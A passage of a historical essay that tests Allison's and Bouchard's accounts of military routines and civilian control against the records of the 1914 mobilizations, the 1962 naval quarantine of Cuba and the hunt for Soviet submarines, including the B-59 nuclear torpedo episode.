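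Trachtenberg's best evidence is Russia's secrecy, since leaders who thought the preparatory measures harmless could have taken them openly. A Russian document from November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy's fears while preparations went ahead. On 29 July 1914, Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

The MIT handout gives a different account of Russia's civilian leaders, suggesting that Sazonov and the tsar did not realize until later in the crisis that mobilization meant war, and that their generals may have talked them into the early measures before then. This is hard to reconcile with the handout's report that Sazonov, on learning of the Austrian ultimatum on 24 July, exclaimed that it meant a European war. The 1913 regulation also casts doubt on this view, since on paper the preparatory period could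 not begin until the foreign minister had agreed that war was inevitable. Sazonov may have treated that requirement as a formality, but he can hardly have thought the measures were safe.

In Berlin, Moltke warned in a memorandum on 28 July that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day as its opponents prepared. Bethmann still thought the Russians were bluffing. On Trachtenberg's account he gave up this idea on the 29th, when he learned of the partial mobilization, and only then told Vienna that Germany would not let Austria drag it into a world war. (The handout mentions a British warning that evening and Belgian preparations as other possible reasons.)

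Trachtenberg argues that the Russian measures that brought war closer also produced the first serious German effort to avoid it, because they convinced Bethmann that the danger was real. If he is right, the timetable story leaves out an important effect of those measures. He still accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilization cut off negotiations that might otherwise have succeeded.

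The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, called the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction because, in his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. The German decision late on 30 July partly supports him, because German leaders were close to mobilizing before they knew about the Russian general mobilization. War would probably have come without it. But German leaders were probably also reacting to Russian and Belgian measures earlier that week, so other countries' mobilizations may still have mattered.

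### How far the plans narrowed the choices

Herwig rejects the idea that Europe slid into war. In each capital, perhaps five to ten people made the decision, and they knew the hazards. This is a good answer to Tuchman, but people can choose deliberately and still have few options. The political scientist Jack Levy had taken up the general problem in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986). In a later study of the July crisis, Levy concluded that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, given the alliances and what each government wanted. Leaders had "some room to maneuver, but not much", and they had less as the crisis went on.

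Mobilization plans are most dangerous when each side believes that falling a few days behind would be disastrous and when leaders have no smaller step that would work. Both conditions largely held in 1914. Russia had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and Germany no longer had one for fighting Russia alone. Staff officers had created both gaps in peacetime, when they could easily have chosen differently.

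Mistaken beliefs about the other side's routines increased the time pressure. Russian and French military leaders thought Germany could mobilize in secret, and the French believed it could do so for a week. German military leaders knew they could not hide mobilization for long. A general who thought the enemy might already be several days ahead had little reason to wait for confirmation, and on 30 July false reports that German mobilization had begun helped push Russia into general mobilization.

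Routine explains much less about the sharpest split in Berlin, between Moltke and Bethmann. Eleven hours after Bethmann asked Austria-Hungary to accept a settlement, Moltke sent a telegram urging it to mobilize, though no timetable required him to. The MIT handout leaves his motive open. He may have reluctantly concluded that Germany had to keep pace with its neighbors, in which case the mobilization schedules largely explain his decision. Or he may have wanted a war with Russia for months and feared that Bethmann was about to prevent it, which would make the schedules mostly a pretext.

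## The naval quarantine of Cuba, October 1962

Allison used the blockade of Cuba to show an organization carrying out its own plan against a president's wishes. Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev as much time as possible to think before an American warship stopped a Soviet freighter. In Allison's account, the Navy resisted Kennedy's order to move its ships closer to Cuba, Soviet ships got through as a result, and the Navy's top admiral told the secretary of defense to go back to his office. Twenty years later, Bouchard reexamined these events using the Navy's orders, CIA reports and the recollections of dozens of officers, and rejected most of Allison's account.

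### Allison's version

On Tuesday 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, attended a briefing on the blockade. The Navy meant to intercept Soviet ships far out in the Atlantic, beyond the reach of jets based in Cuba. Ormsby-Gore suggested to Kennedy that a line nearer the island would give the Soviet leaders more time. Two of Kennedy's aides, Arthur Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen, later wrote that the president agreed and had the line moved closer over the Navy's protests.

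Allison concluded that the Navy had not moved the quarantine line closer to Cuba, despite President Kennedy's order. The Navy did not board a ship until Friday morning, when a party from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* searched the freighter *Marucla*. From the time and place of the boarding, Allison calculated that the *Pierce* must have come from the original line, 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip.

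Allison also found a tanker that seemed to have slipped through. Officially, the first tanker to pass was the *Bucharest*, which the Navy hailed on Thursday morning. On Friday, however, a crowd in Havana welcomed a Soviet tanker for "running the blockade", and photographs showed that it was the *Vinnitsa*. A tanker making 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a ship at the line on Thursday morning could not have reached Havana by Friday. The *Vinnitsa* must therefore have passed earlier. Allison thought it "quite probable" that the Navy's resistance had forced Kennedy to let one or more ships through.

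### Where the line was

Allison was right about the position of the line. Bouchard established from Navy records that it consisted of twelve destroyer stations, code-named "Walnut", on an arc 500 nautical miles (about 575 ordinary miles) from Cape Maisi. It was in place from 24 to 30 October. The Navy then replaced it with "Chestnut", a line of eight stations just outside the Bahamas, about 280 nautical miles from Cuba at its closest. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, an official day-by-day record, gives the same 500-mile arc and notes that it lay beyond the range of the Soviet IL-28 bombers in Cuba.

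Robert Kennedy remembered the episode differently, writing in his memoir that the president had the line pulled in from 800 miles to 500. Schlesinger and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also recalled a line at 800 miles. Bouchard concluded that all three were mistaken.

In 1978 the political scientist Dan Caldwell examined the question using the positions of eleven ships. Bouchard found three errors. Only five of the eleven had stations on the line, and one of the others, the carrier *Randolph*, was not part of the blockade force. Positions from before about 9 a.m. on 24 October are those of ships still on their way from port. Later positions are also unreliable, because ships often left their stations to refuel or to follow Soviet ships.

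Allison's calculation about the *Pierce* has the same weakness. According to the Navy Department Library, the destroyer spent much of Thursday following an East German cruise ship that the *Pierce*'s crew had mistaken for the *Marucla*. The coordinates in the Navy's records place the boarding more than 500 nautical miles from the *Pierce*'s station and only about 370 from Cape Maisi. Allison's answer was right, but he based it on a ship that had left its station long before the boarding.

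His story about the tanker is wrong. According to the CIA's daily report for 25 October, which Bouchard cites, no Soviet ship had entered the zone since the quarantine began. Two had reached Cuba since 23 October: the *Vinnitsa* and the *Leninsky Komsomol*, a freighter that delivered IL-28 bombers on the day the quarantine took effect. Kennedy had not let either ship through, because both were already well inside the zone when the quarantine began.

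The CIA's statement was not quite accurate, though. On the night of 24 October the Navy had orders to keep the *Bucharest* from crossing the quarantine line, but it lost contact with the tanker and found it the next morning already inside. So a Soviet ship did cross before any warship challenged it, as Allison suspected, but this happened because the Navy had lost track of it.

### What Kennedy ordered on 23 October

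Kennedy apparently spoke to McNamara about the line that evening, but Bouchard had no record of his exact words. He considered four possibilities:

1. **Kennedy gave a clear order to move the line, and Anderson refused.** Bouchard thought this highly unlikely. The White House tracked the Navy's ships on its own charts, and McNamara went to Flag Plot, the Navy's operations center, at least once a day, so they would have noticed and would not have tolerated it. Admiral Alfred Ward, who commanded the blockade force, also recalled Anderson agreeing on 20 October that Cuban forces were no serious threat beyond about 180 miles and that the line could be closer.
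2. **Kennedy thought the line was at 800 miles, asked for 500, and learned that it was already there.** This would explain Robert Kennedy's memory. But the plan specified 500 miles, and Anderson had briefed the president on it two days earlier.
3. **Kennedy raised the idea of moving the line to 300 miles, then let McNamara or Anderson talk him out of it.** Robert Kennedy may have mistaken a suggestion for an order. He wrote that his brother had ordered the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, when the president had only asked officials to study the idea. Anderson, however, said he had not tried to talk anybody out of moving the line.
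4. **Kennedy told McNamara to delay the first boardings, and suggested a closer line as one way to do it.** McNamara consulted Anderson and left the line alone, but specified that no ship was to be boarded before reaching it.

Bouchard preferred the fourth explanation, which depends on the difference between intercepting a ship and boarding it. A destroyer intercepted a ship by coming within a few miles to identify it and then following it, perhaps by radar from over the horizon. Captains were free to do this well beyond the arc, and Kennedy had reason to fear that they would board ships there too. Scott Sagan, who has written on nuclear alerts, had already argued that the president's order probably only held the Navy to the line it had planned. In Bouchard's reading, Kennedy got the delay he wanted while the Navy kept its distance from Cuban aircraft.

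This is the most plausible of the four, but the evidence for it is thin. It requires Anderson to have recommended staying at 500 miles, and he denied arguing for that. The ships' instructions for the first boardings gave a time, 10 a.m. on Wednesday, but no place. The Navy's day-by-day record for 23 October mentions a call from Kennedy to McNamara about how soon American forces could invade Cuba, but nothing about the line, though the Navy had little reason to publicize a dispute with the president. Bouchard's case against insubordination rests partly on what admirals told him in 1988, when they were recalling events 25 years old and had reputations to protect.

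Whatever Kennedy ordered came too late to influence the Soviet decision to turn ships back. According to the CIA, the ships reversed course around noon on 23 October, Washington time, hours before he signed the quarantine proclamation. All sixteen freighters that American intelligence suspected of carrying military cargo eventually turned around.

### The quarrel in Flag Plot

Allison took his account of the quarrel from the journalist Elie Abel. On 24 October, after the Soviet ships had stopped, McNamara went to Flag Plot and questioned Anderson harshly, asking who would make the first interception, whether Russian-speaking officers were on board, and how the Navy would deal with submarines. When he asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo, Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there." McNamara replied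 that he didn't give a damn what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson suggested McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

Bouchard pointed out that the Navy's regulations contained no guidance on blockades, so the book in Anderson's hand would have been *Law of Naval Warfare*, which explained how to stop and search a ship. Anderson was therefore showing McNamara the procedure that his crews used two days later, rather than falling back on tradition.

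Anderson gave his own version in an oral history. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Index to Series of Taped Interviews with Admiral George W. Anderson, Jr* says that "McNamara's people" later reported the incident, in which McNamara took offense at a remark of Anderson's. It also lists Anderson's complaint that McNamara wanted him to get into every detail, even asking his ships to confirm that they had language officers.

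The question about language officers was a good one. The Navy's plan called for Russian speakers both to hail Soviet ships and to join the boarding parties. Bouchard learned that seven interpreters had reported to the cruiser *Canberra* for distribution to the other ships, and they may have been the only ones available, although nineteen ships might have had to board a Soviet vessel on the first day.

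The sources disagree about when the quarrel took place and what it was about. Bouchard usually dates it to the evening of 24 October, but once to 23 October. He writes in a footnote that no substantial policy issue was involved, but later writes that the two men clashed over how closely Washington should control ships at sea. According to the Navy Department Library's entries, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, visited the Navy's intelligence plot at about 9:45 p.m. on the 24th, when a different admiral was on duty for Anderson. The following night, McNamara and Anderson discussed at length there how to carry out a quarantine of aircraft. Neither entry mentions a quarrel.

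Bouchard concluded that the quarrel had more to do with two strong-willed men under stress than with organizations. Admirals who did not have to deal with McNamara in person resented civilian control much less, which supports his conclusion well. Ward thought it natural for politicians to decide which ships to stop, because sinking a Soviet one could have started a world war.

But Anderson also objected on principle. In the oral history, as Bouchard quotes it, he said he had set out to "prevent any intrusion by McNamara or anybody else" into the direct operations of ships. Early in the crisis he had told a colleague that this was "a Navy show". Kennedy may have encouraged this view. *Cordon of Steel* (Utz 1993) quotes the president telling Anderson that "it looks as though this is up to the Navy."

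Bouchard makes too much of one memorandum that Anderson sent McNamara on 23 October, which reads more like a progress report than a challenge. Bouchard quotes Anderson as writing that from now on he did not intend to interfere with the commanders at sea, and calls this throwing down the gauntlet. But in the Navy's record the sentence continues, "unless we get some additional intelligence information". In the rest of the memorandum, Anderson told McNamara which Soviet ships the Navy planned to intercept and warned him about submarines.

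### How Washington controlled the ships

Naval staffs wrote the orders for the quarantine in about three days. According to Bouchard, they adapted a plan for a total blockade that the Atlantic Fleet had issued on 3 October. Admiral Robert Dennison, the commander in the Atlantic, drew up the new version with Ward on 20 October. Kennedy heard a briefing on it the next day, and McNamara approved it that evening. The only major change was to take fuel off the list of prohibited goods.

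At first Kennedy approved the ships to be boarded and the starting time, and left the rest to the Navy. From around midday on 24 October, after reports that the Soviet ships had stopped, no commander could board a ship of any nationality without permission from the White House. Dennison and Ward still decided where their own ships went and which vessels to follow. Bouchard calls the general method control by negation, which means that commanders act on their own orders while a superior watches and steps in only to forbid something. Boarding was an exception because it required prior approval.

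Bouchard found no sign that political leaders gave detailed orders directly to local commanders, although Allison wrote in *Essence of Decision* that they did so repeatedly. Orders went from McNamara to Taylor or Anderson, then to Dennison, then Ward. The White House could listen to the ships by long-range voice radio, but about three dozen captains told Bouchard they had never heard Kennedy or McNamara on it.

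Washington's demands for detail, including McNamara's, helped overload the communications system. Monthly message traffic more than tripled, and the most urgent messages took up to 48 hours to arrive. An order from one officer in Key West took 38 hours to reach his flagship, 150 miles away, and he had meanwhile sent it by helicopter. Rear Admiral Ernest Christiansen, aboard the carrier *Essex*, never received the order to join the blockade force, although his ship was supposed to stop a Soviet freighter the next morning. The *Essex* got into position only because Christiansen had already moved it on his own authority, showing the kind of independence that McNamara distrusted.

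### The boarding of the *Marucla*

Kennedy's officials changed the plan again on Thursday 25 October. According to the Navy Department Library, Gilpatric called from the White House at 11 a.m. with instructions to leave the *Bucharest* alone and to board a ship from outside the Soviet bloc, but not a tanker, that same day. Until then the Navy had been pursuing the closest suspect ships. The new order scattered several destroyers across the ocean in search of a suitable ship.

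The Americans considered boarding a Greek ship and then chose the Lebanese *Marucla*, whose name was first misread as "Zaruwi". The *Pierce* followed the wrong vessel, and a false report came in that the *Marucla* had turned around. An aircraft from the *Essex* finally found it at 9 p.m.

The boarding went smoothly. At 7:50 the next morning, a party from the *Pierce* and a second destroyer, the *Joseph P. Kennedy*, went aboard. They checked the manifest, opened one hold because it contained "electro-measuring instruments", and left half an hour later. The captain of the *Kennedy* told Bouchard that he had followed the standard manual. The orders excluded the part that applied only in wartime. The captain of the *Pierce* said he had received no guidance from above during the search.

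This episode contradicts Allison's claim that leaders can hardly change a program once it is running. Civilians changed this one halfway through for political reasons, and the Navy complied, though a day late and with some blundering. Nearly all the confusion came in the improvised part, the search for a ship that would suit the White House, while the rehearsed part took thirty minutes. This supports Allison's view that organizations do best what they have practiced.

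### Why the blockade stayed under control

Bouchard found no serious decoupling among the naval forces, partly because Kennedy and McNamara had checked the mission orders and rules of engagement beforehand. He was cautious about generalizing from this. The slow pace of the blockade helped, but Kennedy had not chosen it explicitly for that reason. There were no fast engagements with aircraft or missiles, and the Americans had no reason to seize the only Soviet ships that approached the line. Dennison later said that the quarantine had succeeded without ever being tested.

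If a ship's captain still refused a search after the warning and disabling shots that Anderson had described to Kennedy, the orders were for Americans to board by force and take control. If the boarding party met organized resistance, "the ship will be destroyed." No encounter went beyond the first steps of this procedure. Had a Soviet crew resisted, an American officer could have followed his instructions exactly and still caused the disaster Kennedy was trying to prevent, unless somebody in Washington intervened in time.

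Even the uneventful operation produced a misreading of the kind that worries students of inadvertent escalation. A Navy patrol plane flashed a powerful searchlight at a Soviet merchant ship to photograph it, and the ship's captain thought he was under attack. The Soviet government protested but did not treat the incident as deliberate hostility. Bouchard credits the frequent messages between the two capitals, which allowed each side to complain about an incident instead of answering it with force. (Encounters with Soviet submarines were more dangerous than any with merchant ships.)

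### The delayed U-2 flight and the air-strike estimate

The first of Allison's two other main examples from the crisis was the late discovery of the missiles, which he blamed on intelligence agencies' routines. An agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but the report did not reach CIA headquarters until the 21st. On the 19th, the government's senior intelligence board had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put such missiles in Cuba. Allison thought the board's conclusion was reasonable given the information that had reached it, and noted that faster reporting would have endangered agents.

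This part of the argument is sound. His account of the missing U-2 flights is weaker, since Rusk and Bundy's ban on direct overflights explains much of their absence. Bouchard adds that Kennedy's insistence on photographs before acting devalued every other kind of evidence. That insistence was the president's policy and had little to do with routine.

The second example is the estimate that helped to rule out an air strike. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favored a "surgical" attack on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead gave them a plan for as many as 500 sorties against targets including airports, storage depots and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy he could not guarantee that a surgical strike would be more than 90 percent effective. Allison called this estimate false. Air Force planners had classed the missiles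 as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would hit them. During the second week of the crisis, civilian experts worked out that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and a surgical strike became an option again.

Bouchard partly blames McNamara, who had told the Joint Chiefs in a memorandum of 2 October to concentrate on being able to remove Castro's government, the harder of two possible objectives. Officers who then proposed a very large attack were partly doing what he had asked. Allison may also exaggerate how much the word "mobile" mattered. The Pentagon counted more than 30 missiles in Cuba, so a strike that destroyed nine in ten would have left about three. Even with a better estimate, no general could have promised Kennedy that none would survive. Kennedy also had to consider a moral objection, since several advisers compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor.

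The air-strike estimate is still Allison's best example. Planners applied a standard category to an unusual weapon, and the president made his choice before anyone had checked whether it fit. The quarantine line is his worst example, because the evidence that the Navy openly resisted is so poor.

Allison did not use a small incident that would have supported his argument better. At about 9 a.m. on 24 October, McNamara received a routine briefing on merchant ships. At the same time, according to the Navy Department Library, Flag Plot received the first radio bearings suggesting that some Soviet ships had turned around. The officers considered the report inconclusive and did not tell McNamara, who was preparing to stop those ships. Kennedy heard the news about an hour later, just as the quarantine was taking effect, and ordered a pause in the boardings. The officers had treated an unconfirmed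 report with the usual caution of good staff officers, and had not defied Kennedy or McNamara.

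## The hunt for Soviet submarines during the Cuban crisis

The quarantine orders covered submarines as well as freighters. Kennedy's advisers worried that submarines might carry nuclear warheads to Cuba or attack the American ships on the quarantine line. A destroyer could hail a freighter with a signal lamp, but in 1962 navies had no agreed way to tell a foreign submarine to surface, so the US Navy devised one in an evening. Four days later American destroyers used it on B-59, a Soviet submarine that, unknown to anyone in Washington, carried a nuclear torpedo.

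### How the Navy hunted a submarine

A fully submerged diesel submarine runs on batteries. To recharge them, it must run its diesel engines, which need air, so it has to surface or stay just below and raise a breathing tube called a snorkel. A hunter can therefore defeat a submarine without firing, by tracking it until it runs out of power and breathable air. In a 1997 talk, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov, a Soviet officer aboard B-59, said the Americans called this "hunt to exhaustion".

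The search narrowed in stages. Listening posts on the seabed and on shore gave a submarine's rough location. Patrol planes then dropped floating listening devices called sonobuoys and flew low with instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. Helicopters lowered sonar into the water to pinpoint the submarine. Destroyers arrived last and circled it in a formation called a pinwheel, which they could keep up for days.

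The Navy had been tracking Soviet submarines in the Atlantic like this for years, and the officers tracking them in October 1962 told Bouchard that they had followed normal peacetime procedures. The two exceptions were the new signal to surface and the live homing torpedoes on antisubmarine aircraft. Commanders could order aircraft to carry the torpedoes on their own authority, and Bouchard could not establish whether Kennedy knew.

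### The surfacing signals

On the evening of 23 October McNamara went to Anderson's office to ask how a ship could signal a Soviet submarine to surface. Anderson was in a meeting, so his deputy for fleet operations, Vice Admiral Griffin, worked out a procedure with the Atlantic Fleet's staff, and McNamara approved it at once. A ship or aircraft would drop four or five small explosive charges and might also send the letters IDKCA, meaning "rise to surface", by sonar. The submarine was then supposed to surface on an easterly course.

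Aircraft used practice depth charges, which the Navy routinely dropped near its own submarines in exercises. Destroyers did not normally carry these, so their crews used hand grenades, which had about the same explosive power. One destroyer commander told Bouchard that a practice charge could not damage a submarine even if it exploded against the hull. The signal was still more aggressive than anything the Navy's peacetime rules allowed. The letters IDKCA did not appear in the international code book, so a Soviet captain could not look them up. A Pentagon spokesman told reporters that the Navy might sink a submarine that refused to cooperate.

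Kennedy and the ExComm discussed the procedure the next morning. According to a chronology by the National Security Archive, Kennedy asked what would happen if a submarine did not surface, and said he did not want the first thing the Americans attacked to be a Russian submarine. McNamara answered that holding back was dangerous too. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) quotes Robert Kennedy's note that these minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President."

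Allison used the submarines as another example of a military routine operating without the president's knowledge. *Essence of Decision* claimed that American destroyers following the Navy's standard procedures had already met Soviet submarines before Kennedy or his advisers knew. Bouchard showed that this was wrong. Kennedy had ordered the Navy on 23 October to give tracking the submarines the highest priority, and the first confirmed contact came at 3:29 p.m. on the 24th, after the ExComm had met. The Navy also readily adopted a signalling procedure that a civilian had requested. Bouchard added that this does not refute Model II, since the signals gave the Navy a tactic it had wanted and could not otherwise use.

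### Whether the Soviet boats received the signals

The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, and the Navy published it in a notice to mariners, the standard warning to ships of all nations. It is much less clear whether Moscow passed it on.

Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that B-59's captain had received the signals in Moscow's broadcast to submarines. His source for this is *October Fury*, a popular history by Peter Huchthausen, who served on one of the American destroyers, and Drent warns that the book contains a lot of imagined dialogue. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never received the message.

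The captains' denials, although given decades later, are probably a better guide than Bouchard's 1988 guess that Moscow did tell them to comply. Bouchard noted that at least three submarines surfaced heading east, but he admitted that they had been heading east already. He also noted that they surfaced fully when they needed only to raise a snorkel. Drent gives a practical reason for this. A Soviet boat using its snorkel could run only two of its three diesels, and it cleared the fumes from its batteries much better in the open air.

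Some of the Americans did not know about the special signals either, including Rear Admiral Christiansen, who commanded the *Essex* group, and the captain of the *Charles P. Cecil*, a destroyer that tracked another Soviet boat for 35 hours.

### The four submarines and their orders

Early on 1 October the submarines B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130 left their base near Murmansk for Mariel, a Cuban port where the Soviet Union planned to base them. NATO called the type "Foxtrot". Each boat carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet planners had told the Presidium, the country's top leadership, about these weapons in a report of 25 September. But the leaders were apparently unaware that the navy had sent diesel submarines instead of nuclear-powered ones, according to CIMSEC's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, which draws on the recollections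 of B-4's captain, Ryurik Ketov.

The orders were hard to carry out because the boats had to cross the Atlantic in secret at an average of ten knots, about twice the speed at which a diesel submarine could stay hidden. According to Arkhipov, on 23 October naval headquarters told them to take up positions northeast of the Bahamas, go to full alert and remain undetected.

Moscow sent messages to the submarines on a fixed schedule, so each captain had to bring his boat near the surface and raise an antenna every day at midnight Moscow time. This was four in the afternoon in the western Atlantic, in daylight and with American aircraft overhead. At least one captain asked for a different hour, and headquarters refused. The crews learned about the crisis mostly from American commercial radio.

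The Foxtrots were built for northern seas. In tropical water the compartments reached 45 to 50°C, and the engine rooms 60°C or more. Each man got about a cup of fresh water a day. The warm water also cooled the batteries poorly, so they charged more slowly and the boats had to stay longer near the surface, where aircraft could find them. After the *Cecil* had exhausted B-36's batteries, the crew needed 36 hours to recharge them instead of the usual ten or twelve.

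### B-59 on 27 October

A patrol plane spotted B-59 on the surface southwest of Bermuda at dusk on 25 October. The aircraft carrier *Randolph* and its destroyers moved in. The times below are local. Most come from the U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book* (1962) for the destroyer *Beale*, and the rest come from Drent and the National Security Archive's chronology.

- Before dawn: An aircraft from the *Randolph* drops sonobuoys in a rain squall and detects the submarine.
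- About 9 a.m.: Another aircraft sees B-59 on the surface, and it dives. Over the following hours aircraft drop charges as a signal to surface.
- Mid-afternoon: An aircraft sights a snorkel, which quickly disappears. Three helicopters find the submarine with sonar.
- 3:50 p.m.: The destroyers *Beale*, *Cony* and *Murray* leave the carrier at 25 knots to investigate.
- 4:40 p.m.: All three have sonar contact and begin to circle.
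- 4:59 p.m.: The *Beale* drops five hand grenades and gets no response.
- 5:10 p.m.: The *Beale* challenges the submarine by sonar, again without a response.
- 5:29 p.m.: The *Cony* drops five more grenades.
- 8:50 p.m.: B-59 surfaces, moving slowly east.
- 8:52 p.m.: Aircraft begin to light up and photograph the submarine.
- 10 p.m.: The *Beale* approaches from behind to pass at 500 yards, with its searchlight on.

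When the *Cony* asked B-59 by flashing light to identify itself, the submarine answered "Ship X" and declined help. It stayed on the surface for two days, surrounded, charging its batteries. On 29 October it dived without warning and got away.

During the hunt, the officer in charge of the destroyers grew frustrated and asked to drop full-size depth charges some distance from B-59 as a stronger signal. His superior, the task group commander, refused. Bouchard, who learned of this from the captain of the *Bache*, another destroyer in the group, gave it only a few lines in 1988, but the request looks far more serious now.

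### What the witnesses said

The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, published in Russian in 2002. Orlov, who led a team of radio eavesdroppers on board, compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were nearly dead, carbon dioxide was close to a lethal level, and men on duty were fainting one after another. After about four hours, something louder than the earlier charges went off. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He lost his temper, said that war might already have started, and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. "We will die, but we will sink them all", Orlov remembered him shouting. Then Savitsky calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

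Parts of this fit the American records well. According to the *Beale*'s log, the submarine surfaced three hours and 51 minutes after the destroyer dropped its first grenades. No larger charge appears in any record, but Drent suggests that the destroyers' grenades may have exploded closer to the hull than those from aircraft. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different from below.

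Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be traveling on B-59. In his 1997 talk, he placed the dangerous moment later, after the boat had surfaced. He said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, and that one switched on powerful searchlights a second or so before firing its cannon. The light blinded Savitsky, who could not give orders. When he could see again, it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov remarked that a captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the boat was under water, nobody would have doubted that the aircraft had attacked it. He did not say that Savitsky gave such an order, did not describe an outburst under water, and left out his own part. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting the headline of a 1995 newspaper article, which he considered a smear on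 the Soviet armed forces.

Ketov gave a third version in 2012, which the National Security Archive published in October 2022 along with Arkhipov's talk. In this version, Savitsky was on the tower and believed that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The command never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was on a different submarine, so he must have heard this from others.

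These accounts disagree about where Savitsky gave the order, what provoked him and whether anyone received it. The National Security Archive counts Orlov among the witnesses who confirm the scene on the tower, but his published recollection puts the outburst underwater. Savitsky may have lost control twice, or the survivors may have combined two memories. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference, and no one has cited an account by him. Burr and Blanton reported that in 2002 the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given such an order. One of them, Ketov, seems to have changed his mind by 2012.

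The shooting is also doubtful. Drent points out that the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns and that their crews did not report any firing. This does not rule out shooting, because Arkhipov also counted four land-based Neptunes overhead. The *Beale*'s log does confirm the searchlights.

The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59. The omission could mean that nothing much happened, but the National Security Archive takes it as a sign that the commanders meant to keep the episode secret. The commanders were willing to accuse the Americans, since they claim in the same draft that somebody fired a torpedo at B-36 and missed.

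### Who had to agree to fire

Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions a vote among the officers or a rule requiring one. In Orlov's account, the captain asked for advice and then made up his own mind. In the popular version, three officers held a kind of vote and only Arkhipov said no. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the captain and Maslennikov had agreed, and that their approval would normally have been enough.

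The sources disagree about when the submarines were allowed to use their weapons. Arkhipov quoted a written instruction that allowed *conventional* weapons on an order from the head of the navy or in response to an armed attack. Drent, citing the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's interviews with submarine veterans, reports that nuclear torpedoes needed a special order from the minister of defense. But according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Comes to the Front*, a page on a website about the *Cecil*, a senior officer told the captains before they left that they could use nuclear torpedoes if depth charges ruptured the hull, if they surfaced and gunfire hit them, or if Moscow ordered it. Drent finds this version less credible.

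An episode on B-130 suggests that captains needed permission from headquarters to arm a nuclear torpedo. In Huchthausen's account, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered the torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, mainly to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the weapon told him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later said he had never intended to fire it.

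Even on the looser reading, Savitsky had no authority to use the nuclear torpedo on 27 October, because nothing had broken the hull or hit the boat. It is not known whether anything besides discipline would have stopped him.

### Bouchard's judgment reconsidered

In 1988 Bouchard concluded that there had been no significant incidents between American forces and Soviet submarines. His evidence about the American side was good and mostly holds up. The Navy used the signals McNamara had approved and fired no weapons, and when one officer wanted to go further, his commander stopped him. But Bouchard had almost no evidence from inside the submarines, and three of his reasons for thinking the hunt was safe have weakened.

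Bouchard's first argument was that Moscow never protested, although it complained quickly about American treatment of its merchant ships. He thought it would hardly have ignored a serious incident. But the captains concealed what happened on B-59, and a Soviet report of a torpedo attack on B-36 apparently led to no protest either.

He also believed, wrongly, that Khrushchev had recalled the boats by about 25 October and that the Navy was therefore chasing crews who only wanted to go home. B-59 was in its assigned patrol area on full alert, and three of the four boats stayed on patrol until mid-November.

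Finally, Bouchard assumed that Soviet captains recognized practice charges because they had heard them before. Perhaps Savitsky did, but recognizing the sound in an exercise is different from recognizing it in the dark at 50°C, after days without news, when war seems likely. *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Savranskaya, 2005), which draws on interviews with participants and new Russian sources, concludes that poor communications, failing equipment and the tactical situation might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

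Bouchard had written that a Soviet submarine could have mistaken the signals for an attack and fired a torpedo. He did not know how close this may have come to happening, or that the torpedo might have carried a nuclear warhead.

This failure differs from the one Allison described. Kennedy and McNamara knew about the American procedure, discussed it and worried about the right thing. They lacked information about the other side's weapons and the state of its crews, which closer attention to their own Navy would not have provided. By Bouchard's test, an order from Savitsky to prepare the torpedo would be a case of decoupling on the Soviet side, with at least two of his causes present: failed communications and events moving too fast for Moscow to follow.

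The hunt also outlasted the worst of the crisis. On 28 October, after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Atlantic Fleet ordered its ships to take no forceful action against any shipping. Two days later the destroyer *Blandy* was still pursuing B-130. Drent, citing Huchthausen, who was on the *Blandy*'s bridge, recounts that the ship's sonar operators mistook the submarine's decoys for torpedoes and that the captain prepared to fire back. When B-130 surfaced, a sailor pointed a gun at it, and Shumkov got ready to fire in turn. That same day Anderson noted that the Soviets were "providing excellent submarine services" to his antisubmarine forces.

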